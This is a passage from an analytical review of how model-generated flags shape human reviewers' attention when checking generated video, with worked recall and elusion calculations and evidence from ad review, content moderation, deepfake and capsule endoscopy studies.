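e = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

In the running example (p = 0.05, s = 0.8, a = 0.1), 200 of the 17,300 unflagged segments are defective, so the elusion rate is about 1.2%. A reviewer watching the whole batch would see a defect in one segment in 20 on average, compared with about one in 86 in the unflagged part. If the model's recall rose to 0.9 with the same rate of false flags, the unflagged part would have a defect in only about one segment in 172.

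The drop from 5% to 1.2% is smaller than the laboratory drop from 50% to 1%, so it may cause fewer extra misses. Suppose reviewers recognise 60% of unflagged defects at the original rate but only 50% at the lower one. Reviewers who played all the unflagged footage would then find 100 defects instead of 120. Earlier calculations kept that 60% fixed, so they may overstate how many defects reviewers would find with free playback or with full viewing while the flags are shown.

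Rarity also affects each kind of defect separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, thinks players adjusted their search to how often each item turned up.

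A flagging model whose recall varies by defect type would distort that adjustment. In the earlier example, a reviewer who watches only flagged segments sees 760 vanishing objects and 40 impossible falls, a ratio of 19 to one, although the true ratio in the footage is four to one. When the reviewer does play some unflagged footage, they have learned not to expect falls, yet falls make up 160 of the 200 defects in the unflagged footage.

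Researchers disagree about how much of the rarity effect comes from haste. In some experiments, people who could correct their last answer caught many of their own misses, which suggests that they had pressed the wrong key too quickly. With realistic X-rays of luggage, the chance to correct did not remove the effect. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) tested the effect both in ordinary search and with images shown in rapid succession, where the viewer cannot decide when to stop looking. As its title suggests, the paper attributes at least some of the misses to perception. If that applies to video, reviewers required to play the footage to the end would still miss some of what it shows.

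A cue can also indicate that a defect is unlikely in a particular segment. People miss more targets when a cue indicates that the next display probably has none. A blank stretch on a timeline of flags is such a cue, and it is usually correct.

### Skipped footage never appears on the screen

Most of this evidence comes from still images or simulated cockpits, and many of the participants were students or online volunteers with nothing at stake. In those settings, anything the aid failed to mark stayed in view. In Skitka's simulator, a gauge stayed in its red zone for up to ten seconds on the same screen as the joystick task, so participants could catch it with one well-timed glance. On the chest X-rays, even the fastest radiologist's gaze covered about half of the lungs.

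A reviewer who jumps from a flag at two minutes to the next one at five will miss a melting hand at three, however observant they are. In the formula from the first section, u is the chance that a reviewer recognises an unflagged defect in material they are viewing, and w is the share of unflagged footage they watch. Experiments on still images mostly measure a fall in u. Skipping all unflagged footage sets w to zero, so the value of u makes no difference.

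Dragging the playhead along the timeline is a compromise between watching footage and skipping it, but it shows very little. If someone drags through a ten-minute video in ten seconds on a screen that refreshes 60 times a second, at most one frame appears for each second of footage. A three-second defect is on the screen for about a twentieth of a second. Defects in motion would be especially hard to see, because the viewer gets only a few stills with large gaps between them.

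Jumping between flags can also make reviewers misjudge the flagged segments. If a cup disappears behind a box and is gone when the box moves, a reviewer needs to have seen the cup go behind the box to know that it is missing. Someone who starts at the flag may see only a box and an empty table, decide that nothing is wrong and reject a correct flag. An X-ray reader who goes straight to the mark can still compare it with the rest of the image, because all the evidence is in that one image.

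Video review has some advantages over flying and radiology. Reviewers can pause and rewind, and they do not have to steer an aircraft at the same time. Skipping is also easier to detect than inattention, because ordinary playback software can log which seconds of a video a reviewer never played, whereas finding which part of an X-ray a radiologist overlooked requires an eye tracker.

Video reviewers will probably also search less where a fairly reliable aid flags nothing, as people did in both the cockpit and letter-search studies. The sizes of these effects do not carry over, however. Students missed 41% of unannounced events, but video reviewers could miss a far higher share of unflagged defects if they skip unflagged footage, or a lower share if they are professionals with enough time.

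### When skipping pays

Suppose none of this applied, and reviewers were tireless and equally alert to rare and common defects. They might still skip unflagged footage because watching it doesn't pay. Let c be what it costs the reviewer to play one unflagged segment, and v what finding a defect is worth to them, after subtracting the effort of labelling it. They gain by skipping when

e · u · v < c

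With an elusion rate of 1.2% and u at 0.6, a reviewer finds one defect for every 144 unflagged segments played, or 9.6 minutes of playback at four seconds each. In flagged segments, the reviewer finds one about every 15 seconds. If the reviewer's time is worth a hypothetical $20 an hour, an unflagged defect costs $3.20 to find and a flagged one costs 8 cents.

Skipping is therefore a sound choice for any reviewer to whom a find is worth less than $3.20, and for many its value, v, is negative. A reviewer paid a flat fee per video earns nothing extra for finding a defect but has to mark its start and end, choose a category and describe it. Unless professional pride or fear of a reprimand makes up for this extra work, v is negative and watching is not worthwhile at any elusion rate.

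Pay based on expected viewing time, which the crowd workers for *SLVMEval* received, on its own still leaves workers a reason to skip footage, because they earn the same amount in less time. Hourly pay works better because workers earn the same per hour whether they watch everything or jump between flags, but a quota of videos per hour brings back the incentive to skip.

The organisation has its own version of the sum. Let V be the loss it avoids when a reviewer finds a defect, and suppose it values the reviewer's time at the same rate. Skipping is then good for the reviewer and bad for the organisation when

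v < c / (e · u) < V

In the example, the middle term is $3.20. Playing all 17,300 unflagged segments would take about 19 hours, cost $384 and find 120 defects. If each missed defect costs the organisation $10, those finds are worth $1,200, so the organisation loses $816 when everyone skips, even though each reviewer has made a sensible decision. If a missed defect costs only $2, the finds are worth $240, and the organisation is better off if reviewers skip.

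The rarity of defects raises the cost further. If u fell from 0.6 to 0.4 because reviewers had stopped expecting defects, each find would take 14.4 minutes and cost $4.81. The higher cost would discourage reviewers from watching, and the lack of practice might lower u again.

A team with too few reviewers has a stronger argument for skipping unflagged footage. Reviewers find about 240 defects an hour in flagged segments and about six an hour in unflagged ones, so as long as flagged segments are waiting, the team will find the most defects by watching only those. But not all defects are equally useful. Another flagged defect is probably one more vanishing object, while an unflagged one may be the first evidence that the model cannot recognise an impossible fall.

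The reviewer doesn't know e and has to guess it from experience. Watching only flagged segments provides no information about e, and a short check of unflagged ones can easily mislead. At the rates in the example, a conscientious reviewer who watches 100 unflagged segments has an even chance of finding nothing, and could reasonably decide that watching another 100 isn't worth seven minutes.

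## Studies of reviewers working with flagged video

No study found so far directly tests how flags affect the search for other defects in long generated videos. Such a test would give flags to only some reviewers and let all of them choose how much to watch. It would also need a list of every real defect, compiled by people who never saw the flags, so that researchers could count the unflagged defects each group found. The closest studies use very short ads, real footage or scores for a whole video, and few counted what reviewers missed.

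### The same ads with and without flags

Agarwaal and colleagues made the most direct comparison of reviews with and without flags. Five of Anoki's own reviewers checked 120 generated ads (562 scenes) for 20 products with the models' flags on screen. Most ads got three reviews, but 40 got only one. A scene counted as showing the product incorrectly if more than half of the ad's reviewers marked it. Two people then reviewed 60 of these ads (280 scenes) with the flags hidden. One had never seen the ads, and the other had reviewed them with flags about two weeks earlier.

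With flags, the majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of the scenes. Without flags, the two reviewers averaged 26%. The 95% interval for the gap is 24 to 39 points. The returning reviewer marked 57% of scenes with flags and 19% without, even though any memory of the flags should have narrowed the difference. Haste doesn't explain the gap either. In reviews without flags that took at least 4.1 minutes, the median time with flags, the reviewers marked 35% of scenes, while the majority with flags marked 65% on the same ads.

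The flags may have helped reviewers find real defects they would otherwise have missed, or reviewers may have marked good scenes as faulty because the model flagged them. Reviewers can easily make false marks on Anoki's page, because giving a flag a thumbs up copies it into their answer. Reviewers accepted 75% of the product flags, but only 46% of the model's flags were right on the 120 scenes that people had labelled blind.

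The 75% acceptance rate could reflect over-trust or a higher share of correct flags. Agarwaal and colleagues point out that the ads in this round probably had more defects, which would make more of the flags correct. A rough calculation supports this explanation. On the blind-labelled scenes, the model flagged 90% of the defective scenes and 33% of the clean ones. If those rates held in this round, where it flagged 68% of the 280 scenes, about 62% of the scenes were defective. Roughly four in five flags would then be right, and accepting 75% of them would be reasonable. If the model instead raised more false alarms on these products than on the earlier ones, many of the accepted flags were commission errors. Reviewers didn't accept everything, since they rejected 153 of the pronunciation model's 187 flags.

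### Marks on unflagged scenes

Testing whether flags draw attention away from the rest of an ad requires looking at the scenes the model did not flag. Agarwaal and colleagues don't report how often reviewers marked those scenes, but approximate rates can be calculated from their percentages. The product model flagged 68% of the 280 scenes, leaving about 90 unflagged. The new reviewer marked 33% of all scenes, or about 92, and 74% of those marks were on flagged scenes. The other 24 or so were on unflagged scenes, which is 27% of them. The same steps give the other rows.

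| Who marked the product wrong | All 280 scenes | About 190 flagged scenes | About 90 unflagged scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reviewer, flags hidden | 33% | 36% | 27% |
| Returning reviewer, flags hidden | 19% | 26% | 4% |
| Majority, flags shown | 58% | 82% | 7% |

With only two reviewers working without flags, whether flags appear to have suppressed attention to unflagged scenes depends mostly on which reviewer serves as the baseline. With flags on screen, the majority marked 7% of those scenes. Without flags, the new reviewer marked 27% and the returning reviewer marked 4%, so only the comparison with the new reviewer suggests suppression. The two reviewers barely agreed about the product when they worked without flags, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

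A majority count also discards any mark made by only one of three reviewers, and most marks on unflagged scenes were of this kind. Among scenes with more than one reviewer, 26 of the 29 unflagged product problems were marked by only one person, compared with 30 of the 260 flagged ones. Those scenes come from 80 ads. If the model flagged 70% of the scenes in those ads, as it did across all 120 ads, an individual reviewer with flags marked about 10% of the unflagged scenes, which is between the rates of the two people who worked without flags.

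Even a fairer comparison of marking rates would not settle the question, because nobody knows how many of the 90 scenes were defective. In the blind-labelled set, 3 of the 64 unflagged scenes were defective. At that rate, the 90 scenes would contain about four defects, and most of the new reviewer's 24 marks would be mistakes. If 62% of all the scenes were defective, as in the calculation above, the model would have missed about 18 defects. The majority marked only six or seven unflagged scenes, so it would have missed at least 11 of them. A low marking rate could therefore mean that flags distracted reviewers from real defects, or that reviewers with flags made fewer false marks.

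The same problem affects the 26 lone marks. Agarwaal and colleagues take them as a sign that unflagged problems are easy to miss, and they may be right, but a lone mark can also be an error. When three people agree about a flagged scene, they agree partly because all three were responding to the same flag.

The script results are stronger evidence that reviewers find problems outside the flags. A language model checked the narration against the product listing for discrepancies, such as a script calling a suitcase "unbreakable" when the listing did not. Reviewers marked a script problem in 88 reviews. The model had found nothing in 60 of those, so a rule that skipped the script question whenever the model found nothing would have skipped it in all 60.

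Some of those 60 may reflect differences in taste, because reviewers agreed poorly about scripts. On the 60 ads in the comparison, 15% of the lines were marked by at least one reviewer, but only 5% by a majority. The model also had less to flag than usual, because software had already rewritten the lines it had flagged earlier in 41 of the 120 ads. Anoki still required reviewers to answer the question about the script for every ad, even when the model had flagged nothing, and this probably helped them find these problems.

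### Attention over a session

One result from the same study favours showing flags. Agarwaal and colleagues divided the returning reviewer's 60 ads into the first, middle and last 20. Without flags, this reviewer marked the product as wrong on 25% of scenes, then 21%, then 12%, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.9 and then 1.5. With flags, the percentages for the same ads were 61%, 50% and 59%. If flags keep a tired reviewer working properly, hiding them could cause reviewers to miss more defects than it helps them catch.

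The evidence for that is weak. The team added this analysis after reading the results, and the new reviewer showed no such decline, marking 31%, 37% and 30% of scenes without flags while median review time fell from 4.3 to 2.5 minutes. The returning reviewer was also seeing the ads for a second time, which may have made the work duller.

A steady rate of marking doesn't prove that reviewers stayed attentive either, because the page requires a vote on every flag, and a tired reviewer who approves most of them will still mark plenty of scenes without looking closely at any. The rate of marks on unflagged scenes over the session would be more informative, because reviewers have to notice those problems unaided. Anoki has released every reviewer's marks along with the models' flags, so other researchers could calculate this rate.

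Reviewers had to play nearly all of each 15-second ad, so the study can provide some evidence of how well they recognise unflagged defects while watching, but not of how much unflagged footage people choose to watch. It covers one company's ads in one market, and the reviewers worked for that company.

### Flags on longer videos

Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews*, tested model flags with content moderators at Google who check videos for violations of an online platform's policies. These moderators have limited time for each video and must remember hundreds of detailed policies. They often have to guess which parts to watch, so they can miss brief violations even without flags to distract them.

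The team tried two kinds of flag, which it calls hints. Version 1 drew the model's scores as line graphs along the timeline for seven common policies, and reviewers could jump to the peaks. Version 2 marked whole segments for 18 policies and let reviewers accept or reject each one. The team set its thresholds to maximize recall while keeping at least 40% of the model's flags correct. The page showed only the top-ranked segments to avoid clutter.

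Two ordinary reviewers and one more experienced reviewer judged each video independently, and Deodhar and colleagues treated the experienced reviewer's decision as correct. The table gives the relative change in the ordinary reviewers' results.

| Change tested | Videos sampled from | Number of videos | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs compared with no flags | All traffic | 3,456 | +9.8% | +1.4% |
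| Segments added to graphs | All traffic | 2,914 | +10.0% | +5.6% |
| Graphs compared with no flags | Videos with flags | 3,319 | +4.2% | +3.6% |
| Segments added to graphs | Videos with flags | 682 | +7.0% | +14.3% |

Every change is an improvement, but the paper gives no starting values or margins of error. A relative gain of 5.6% could mean that recall rose from 50% to 52.8%. The paper also measures precision and recall on one final decision per video, such as whether to take it down. A reviewer who confirms a flagged violation at minute two and misses an unflagged one at minute nine is still scored as correct, because the video comes down either way. A team that wants to label every defect needs to find both violations, but these figures do not measure how many unflagged ones reviewers missed.

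Flags saved time on long videos but not on Anoki's short ads. With the line graphs, reviews of violating videos were 14% shorter when the video ran over ten minutes and 20% shorter when it ran over half an hour. Adding the marked segments lengthened reviews by 3%, but reviewers submitted 24% more labelled segments per video.

The paper does not show which parts of the videos reviewers stopped watching to save that time. They may have skipped more unflagged footage, but this should be compared with their earlier practice, which was already far from full viewing. When reviewers don't have time to watch a whole video, even watching only the flagged segments can be an improvement. For example, if unaided reviewers watch half of a video and recognise 60% of the violations they see, they find 30% of all violations. If they instead watch only the segments flagged by a mediocre model with a recall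 of 0.5, and recognise 90% of the flagged violations, they find 45%.

### Do finds outside the flags rule out automation bias?

Deodhar and colleagues report little sign of automation bias. They note that 56% of the violating segments reviewers submitted under version 2 did not overlap with any flag, so reviewers were still finding violations on their own. Reviewers also accepted only 35% of the flags, close to the 40% precision the team had set for the model.

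The 56% figure is hard to interpret because the flags covered only 18 of hundreds of policies. If most of the violations found outside the flags concerned other policies, they are little evidence of whether reviewers kept searching for what the model was supposed to catch. Suppose reviewers submit 100 segments, 44 of them flagged. Of the other 56, 50 violate policies the model does not cover and six violate policies it does. If the model's recall on its own policies is 0.6 and reviewers confirm every correct flag, the model has missed about 29 violations. Reviewers have found six of these, or about a fifth, but the figure could still be 56% if they had found most of them.

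When the team increased the number of violence-related policies with flags from two to nine, reviewers' recall for violence-related violations rose by 35% in relative terms. The new flags clearly helped, but the published comparison between version 1 and version 2 doesn't show why recall had been lower. Reviewers may have been missing those violations all along, or they may have started to neglect them when the line graphs drew their attention to other policies. Comparing version 1 reviewers with reviewers who had no flags, counting only the policies that version 1 left out, would separate the two explanations.

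The acceptance rate is weak evidence about commission errors, in which reviewers accept wrong flags. If 40 of 100 flags are correct, a reviewer who accepts 35 may have accepted 35 correct flags, or 20 correct and 15 wrong ones. The rate also doesn't measure what reviewers miss in unflagged video.

Deodhar and colleagues argue that automation bias did not affect their main results because the experienced reviewers watched videos comprehensively and looked beyond the flags. These reviewers had no fixed productivity targets, which supports the argument. But if they could also see the flags, they may have missed some of the same violations as the other reviewers, and a violation that all three reviewers miss does not lower measured recall.

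### Half the labelling time on generated driving video

*X-World 1.6* (2026), the carmaker XPeng's report on a generator that simulates driving, describes annotators who mark defects in generated video across seven camera views. A flagging model first examines each view and proposes a defect's category, its start and end frames, and a box around it. Annotators then accept, correct or reject these proposals. On 150 generated videos, the same five annotators needed two days to label from scratch and one day with the model's proposals.

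The report does not compare the number of defects found under the two methods, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the faster labels were equally complete. A quality-control team audits a sample of the annotations, but the report doesn't give the number of missed defects the audits found. It also omits the order in which the annotators used the two methods. If they labelled the same videos from scratch first and then with the other method, they would have been faster the second time anyway.

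The saved day may have come from faster labeling. Drawing boxes and setting start and end frames takes a long time, and a good proposal removes much of that work without anyone watching less video. But annotators would also save time by only glancing at the views where the model proposed nothing, and they would then miss defects.

In a separate test on 420 camera views, the flagging model's recall was 71.7%, so it found nothing wrong in 28% of the views where people had marked a defect. Annotators who skipped every view without a proposal would miss all the defects in those views. The missed views tended to have milder defects, since recall rises to 86.0% when each view is weighted by the penalty people gave it. Both figures are per view, and the model's recall for individual defects may well be lower, because it is easier to recognise that a view with three defects is faulty than to find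 any particular one of them.

XPeng could probably check this with data it already has. If the annotators labelled the same 150 videos both from scratch and from the model's proposals, the company could take the defects they found from scratch that the model did not propose, and count how many they also found when working from the proposals.

### Wrong scores after a full viewing

The studies so far compare people with and without flags, but the researchers didn't know exactly where the model was wrong while people were using it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) solved this by planting errors in a model's output. Their system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored them without help. They then read the model's scores and explanations, rated how much they agreed with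 each, and could revise their own scores. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that the model could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some of its scores were deliberately false.

The analysis covers 26 planted scores, each at least two points away from the model's real score. The experts disagreed with them 44% of the time, compared with 10% for scores that were about right. They disagreed more often when the error was bigger, 29% of the time for scores two points off and 55% for scores four points off. They disagreed somewhat more often when the planted score was too high (51%) than when it was too low (40%).

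In this study, a score that is too high is the closest equivalent to a missing flag, because in both cases the model misses a problem. But 51% probably overestimates how often reviewers notice a missing flag. The experts were asked to respond to every score, whereas a reviewer looking at an unflagged part of the timeline has no score to disagree with. The researchers also kept only errors that a person could verify from the video.

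The experts failed to object to more than half of the planted scores, but they rarely changed their own scores to match. They revised 21% of their scores on items with a planted error and 17% on items where the model was about right. Of the revised scores on planted items, 17% moved toward the false score and away from the correct one. An expert could fail to challenge the model and still leave a sound score in the data, because they had watched the video and recorded a judgement first. People who review only flagged segments have made no such earlier judgement.

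The model also helped the experts. On items without a planted error, their average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. In one video, the narrator put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. Without the model's help, all 12 experts accepted the explanation, but the model caught the mistake. At least one of the experts lacked the biology to judge the explanation, so careful viewing would not have been enough.

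The improvement in the scores is less certain than it looks. One of the researchers set the reference scores after reading the model's comments, and the gain shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when the reference uses only the experts' unaided scores. No group rated the videos a second time without the model, so practice may account for some of the gain. The experts also agreed with one another more after seeing the model's scores. Dong and colleagues treat this as separate evidence that the model helped, but 12 people who see the same score may give more similar scores whether or not it is right.

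Much larger studies of deepfakes tested whether people change their first answer after seeing a model's verdict. In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2021), Groh, Epstein and colleagues asked 15,016 people in two online studies to tell real videos from manipulated ones. People and the leading detection model were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes, so combining them can help. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), a later deepfake study, reports accuracy of 66% for people and 65% for the model. When 9,492 participants could change their first answer after seeing the model's estimate, their accuracy rose to 73%.

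That average includes cases where the model did harm. Groh and colleagues report that a wrong prediction often made participants less accurate. These people had already watched the video and given an answer, as the experts in the teaching study had, but many evidently gave up a correct one. One possible reason is that a real-or-fake question gives an unsure person few reasons to keep their answer, whereas an expert who has scored ten aspects of a lesson has reasons for each score. The size of the benefit also depends on the detector. In *Is this real?*, another comparison of people and machines, people beat a detection algorithm on video but did worse than an algorithm on still images of faces.

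All of these participants knew they were looking for fakes. In the survey for *Diverse Misinformation*, viewers who had not been told to look for fakes were right 51% of the time. The videos and participants differed from those in the earlier experiment, so alertness may not explain the whole 15-point gap. Still, the gap suggests that a reviewer who plays unflagged footage without expecting to find anything may be much less accurate than detection tests imply.

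### First impressions of a flagging model

How much people rely on a model also depends on when they first see it fail. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) gave people a search tool for real cooking videos and asked them to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules. Participants could search for an action, an object and a place, such as washing a carrot in the sink. The tool then separated the videos in which the model had found that activity from the rest. For some participants, it also highlighted the relevant segments below the progress bar, much like the flags on a reviewer's timeline.

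All the participants checked the same rules, but some began with rules the model handled well and others with rules it handled poorly. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made significantly more errors than the others, who relied more on their own judgement but underestimated what the model could do.

People who saw the model's strengths first judged its abilities more accurately, but they still relied on it too much. Skitka's students similarly relied on an aid they knew could fail.

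Participants in the cooking study had to open videos from the "not found" list to check for activities the model had missed. This is closer to the choice a video reviewer faces than the deepfake studies were, because participants in those studies watched the whole clip before they saw the model's prediction. However, the cooking study's task was to answer questions about ordinary footage. Its reported errors also include every kind of wrong answer, so they do not show how many were omissions.

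The order effect still matters for training reviewers. A team that introduces its flagging model with clips where every flag is right may teach new reviewers to trust the unflagged parts too. Starting with clips that contain an obvious unflagged defect should make reviewers more careful, though they may later dismiss correct flags. Nourani and colleagues cite earlier work in which errors that came later reduced people's reliance only temporarily, so the effect of an occasional reminder may wear off.

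## What capsule endoscopy shows about reading only selected frames

Doctors have compared flags-only review with full viewing in capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a camera the size of a large pill. The camera takes about 50,000 pictures over some eight hours as it travels through the gut, and doctors check them for lesions in the small bowel, such as ulcers, polyps and bleeding vessels. A lesion may appear in only a few frames, and reading the whole recording takes between 30 minutes and two hours.

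Some software can shorten this work by showing the reader only selected frames, which amounts to flags-only review. Other programs draw boxes around suspicious spots but keep the whole video, which is closer to free playback. The results also depend on how researchers compiled the reference list of lesions they counted as real when scoring the readers.

### One hundred frames from a whole recording

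TOP100, a tool in the reading software for the PillCam capsule, selects the 100 frames most likely to show a lesion. *Evaluating the Performance of the TOP100 Tool* (Devanand, Caranfil and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,374 examinations at a hospital in Sheffield. An expert had already read each full video as part of the patient's care. A second expert, who did not know the first expert's findings, then looked only at the 100 frames, and the results were compared with the first expert's report.

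Full reading led to a diagnosis in 36.0% of examinations and TOP100 in 27.5%. Giordano, Escapa and colleagues had earlier run a similar test in Barcelona on 111 patients with recent bleeding (*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-aided capsule endoscopy (TOP100)*, 2023). Again, one expert read the full video and another read only the selected frames. The table gives the combined recall of tool and reader, counted by examination.

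| Finding | Sheffield | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| Active bleeding | 64.0% | 12 of 12 |
| Abnormal blood vessels (angioectasia) | 58.2% | 44 of 45 |
| Ulcers | 55.3% | 13 of 17 |
| Erosions (shallow breaks in the lining) | 43.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Strictures (narrowed sections) | 38.6% | – |
| Atrophy (wasting of the lining) | 36.3% | – |
| Tumours or polyps | 20.2% | – |
| Diverticula (small pouches) | 13.0% | – |
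| Bulges | 8.8% | – |
| Varices (swollen veins) | – | 4 of 6 |

Misses are more common for some kinds of finding than others, as they are for models that flag generated video. Recall is highest for bleeding and abnormal vessels in both hospitals, and Giordano and colleagues suggest that the tool mainly suits red lesions. Polyps can look much like the lining around them. The Sheffield percentages imply that full reading found a tumour or polyp in 84 examinations and that the reader of the 100 frames missed it in 67 of them. When the selected frames showed no tumour or polyp, full reading also found none 95% of the time, a figure that is high only because tumours and polyps are rare.

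Recall may have been higher in Barcelona partly because all the patients there had bled within the previous two weeks. The two studies also used different readers. Neither study shows whether a missed lesion was absent from the 100 frames or whether the reader saw it there and dismissed it, so some of the misses may be due to the readers rather than the tool.

The reference lists can also count against the tool. If the person reading the selected frames found something that the reader of the full video had not reported, the researchers counted it as a false alarm, even though there was a picture of it. In Barcelona there were about 23 such finds among lesions likely to bleed. Nobody checked them again, and Giordano and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the tool's performance.

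In the Sheffield paper, the tool and its reader missed ulcers in about 41% of the inflammatory bowel disease examinations in which full reading found them. Devanand and colleagues describe ulcer detection in these patients as comparable to full reading, but their figures do not support this, because they compare the tool's recall in these patients (59.1%) with its recall in all patients (55.3%).

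Neither team accepts TOP100 as a replacement for full reading. Devanand and colleagues recommend it as an aid and for deciding which recordings to read first, but warn that a negative result cannot reliably rule out disease. In Barcelona, the selected frames took a median of 1.9 minutes to read, compared with 23 minutes for the full video. That speed is valuable when a patient is bleeding and needs treatment, but Giordano and colleagues want a full second reading whenever the selected frames show nothing.

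### When a selection beats full reading

Readers can find more lesions in a more generous selection of frames than in the full video. In *Artificial intelligence that determines the clinical significance of capsule endoscopy images*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2020) ran a model on 20 recordings, and it kept 67,008 of the 210,100 frames (31.9%). Three professors had read the full recordings, and the reference list consisted of the 860 lesions that at least two of them agreed on. The kept frames covered 702 of these lesions (81.6%), so anyone who saw only those frames could not have found the other 158.

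Four experts and four trainees read the recordings once with ordinary software and once as a folder of selected frames, at least a week apart. When they read only the selected frames, the experts' recall rose from 34.3% to 73.0% and the trainees' from 24.7% to 53.1%. The experts' average time for all 20 recordings fell from 17.8 hours to 12.4, and the trainees' from 27 hours to 9.8.

These figures fit the formula from the first section. The model's recall s was 0.816, and the experts recognised 628 of the 702 lesions in the selected frames, so f was about 0.89. Multiplying the two gives an overall detection rate of 0.73, far above the experts' 0.34 with the full video. The selection left out 158 lesions, but the experts had missed 565 when they read the full video.

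The scoring probably exaggerates the gain. A lesion counted as found if a reader submitted a frame within ten seconds of the professors' frame for it. With ordinary software, readers submitted one representative frame per lesion, but when they read the selected frames, they submitted every frame they considered significant, which gave them more chances to match. A reader who saw a lesion in the full video but submitted a frame 15 seconds from the professors' frame would have been marked as missing it.

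In *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, Mushtaq, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested software that selects images from a capsule with a camera at each end. Seven experienced readers shared the reading of recordings from 242 patients at two British centres. They read the full videos first and the software's selections weeks or months later. The selection cut the average number of images from about 96,700 to 15,364, and reading time fell from 38.1 minutes to 18.3. To provide a reference for comparison, two experts with over 2,000 readings each reviewed every case with the patient's clinical details and made a diagnosis in 128 patients. The readers missed 19 of these diagnoses with the full video and six with the selection.

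The paper presents the benefit as fewer false alarms and gives full reading a recall of 96.5%. But full reading missed 19 of 128 diagnoses, which is a recall of about 85%. The paper appears to have swapped full reading's recall with its specificity, the share of patients without a diagnosis whom readers correctly cleared. By the paper's own counts, the software raised recall from 85% to 95% and left specificity unchanged.

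Readers spent about three times as long on each remaining image, which may explain why they found more. Fatigue may also matter, since Devanand and colleagues cite earlier work in which detection fell by up to 20% after a reader finished one recording. But the readers in the double-headed study always used the software second, so they may have remembered some cases. The study also counted patients rather than lesions, so a reader who found one ulcer and missed eight could still be counted as successful. Mushtaq and colleagues conclude that the software should complement human expertise and that readers should be able to review every case manually.

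Selection can also fail when software discards useful frames because it classes them as useless. Oh, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Reading of small bowel capsule endoscopy after frame reduction*, used a model to remove frames in which less than half of the bowel lining was visible. For each of 90 recordings, one of two experts read the full version and the other read the reduced version. The study compared their diagnoses with each other, not with a separate reference list. The model removed 40.6% of all frames and more than half of the frames that showed a lesion, but the diagnoses differed in only three cases, because most lesions also appeared in frames it kept. A glitch in generated video that lasts a fraction of a second would not appear again in the kept frames if the software removed that moment.

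In those three cases, the full video had led to a diagnosis of bleeding, a polyp or abnormal vessels, but the reader of the reduced version reported nothing specific. Blood hides the lining, so the model treated bloody frames as poor-quality images. It removed 99% of the frames from one patient who was actively bleeding. A filter that skips blurred or unclear stretches of generated video could make the same mistake, because the blur may be the defect.

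### The whole video with boxes drawn on it

In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues, 2026), readers still had the whole video. An open-source model, SEE-AI, drew boxes around possible lesions in 249 recordings from six Japanese hospitals. Two experienced doctors each read every recording once, about half with boxes and the rest without. Each recording was read with boxes by one doctor and without them by the other.

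The readers found 98.8% of the listed lesions with boxes and 86.4% without. Recall rose most for abnormal blood vessels, which are often small and flat, from 60.9% to 96.7%. Mean reading time fell from 17.9 minutes to 13.7, a much smaller saving than with the selected frames in Barcelona or the double-headed study. In a letter responding to the study, *Open‐Source Artificial Intelligence in Small‐Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, Toth and Koulaouzidis (2026) point out that preparing each annotated video took about an hour, which is not included in the reading times.

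The readers recorded no lesion outside a box, although they could watch the whole video. Toth and Koulaouzidis see a risk of automation bias in this, because readers may come to depend on the prompts. It could also mean that the model had boxed almost every lesion. Miyazono and colleagues had set a very low threshold, and the model drew an average of 1,470 boxes per recording, 63% of which did not mark a confirmed lesion.

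The 18 lesions that readers missed when using the boxes could help settle the question. The other doctor had found all 18 in the plain video, so an expert could see them. If none had a box, the readers missed 18 lesions that the model had not flagged, which would be worrying even in a small sample. If most had boxes, the readers dismissed correct flags. The paper does not report how many had boxes, but it links many of the misses to bubbles, debris or a partial view, which can also cause the model to miss lesions.

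Miyazono and colleagues say doctors must keep reviewing unflagged segments because the model sometimes misses lesions. Toth and Koulaouzidis call for studies of whether experts, non-experts and trainees still find lesions in those segments.

### Lesions missing from the reference list

The 98.8% figure depends on a pooled reference list. Miyazono and colleagues accepted every lesion recorded in both readings and asked a third doctor to judge those recorded in only one. Their totals imply the following counts.

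| | Found without boxes | Missed without boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Found with boxes | 1,321 | 211 |
| Missed with boxes | 18 | m (unknown) |

A lesion that both readings missed never reached the third doctor, so it is not on the list. The true recall with boxes is

R = (1,321 + 211) / (1,321 + 211 + 18 + m)

and the published figure sets m to zero. If both readings had missed another 100 lesions, recall would be 92.8% with boxes and 81.2% without. Readers with boxes would still have found 1.14 times as many lesions as readers without them, whatever the value of m. A pooled list can therefore support a comparison between two ways of reading, but it cannot show how much disease either one leaves behind.

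The table allows a rough guess at m. Readers with boxes missed 18 of the 1,339 lesions found without boxes, or 1.3%. If they also missed 1.3% of the lesions that readers without boxes missed, m would be about three. That is probably too low, because a bubble that hides an ulcer from one reader tends to hide it from the other reader and from the model. A better estimate would require checking footage in which neither reading found anything.

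Capsule endoscopy studies often use pooled lists of findings as their reference standard. *Conventional small-bowel capsule endoscopy reading vs proprietary artificial intelligence auxiliary systems* (Cortegoso Valdivia, Fantasia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies. In most of them, experts settled only the disagreements between full reading and AI-assisted reading, so a mistake shared by both counted as correct. In the four studies that reported results by patient, full reading produced one false alarm among 8,373 patients and AI-assisted reading produced none. These near-perfect scores are partly a result of how the studies settled disagreements.

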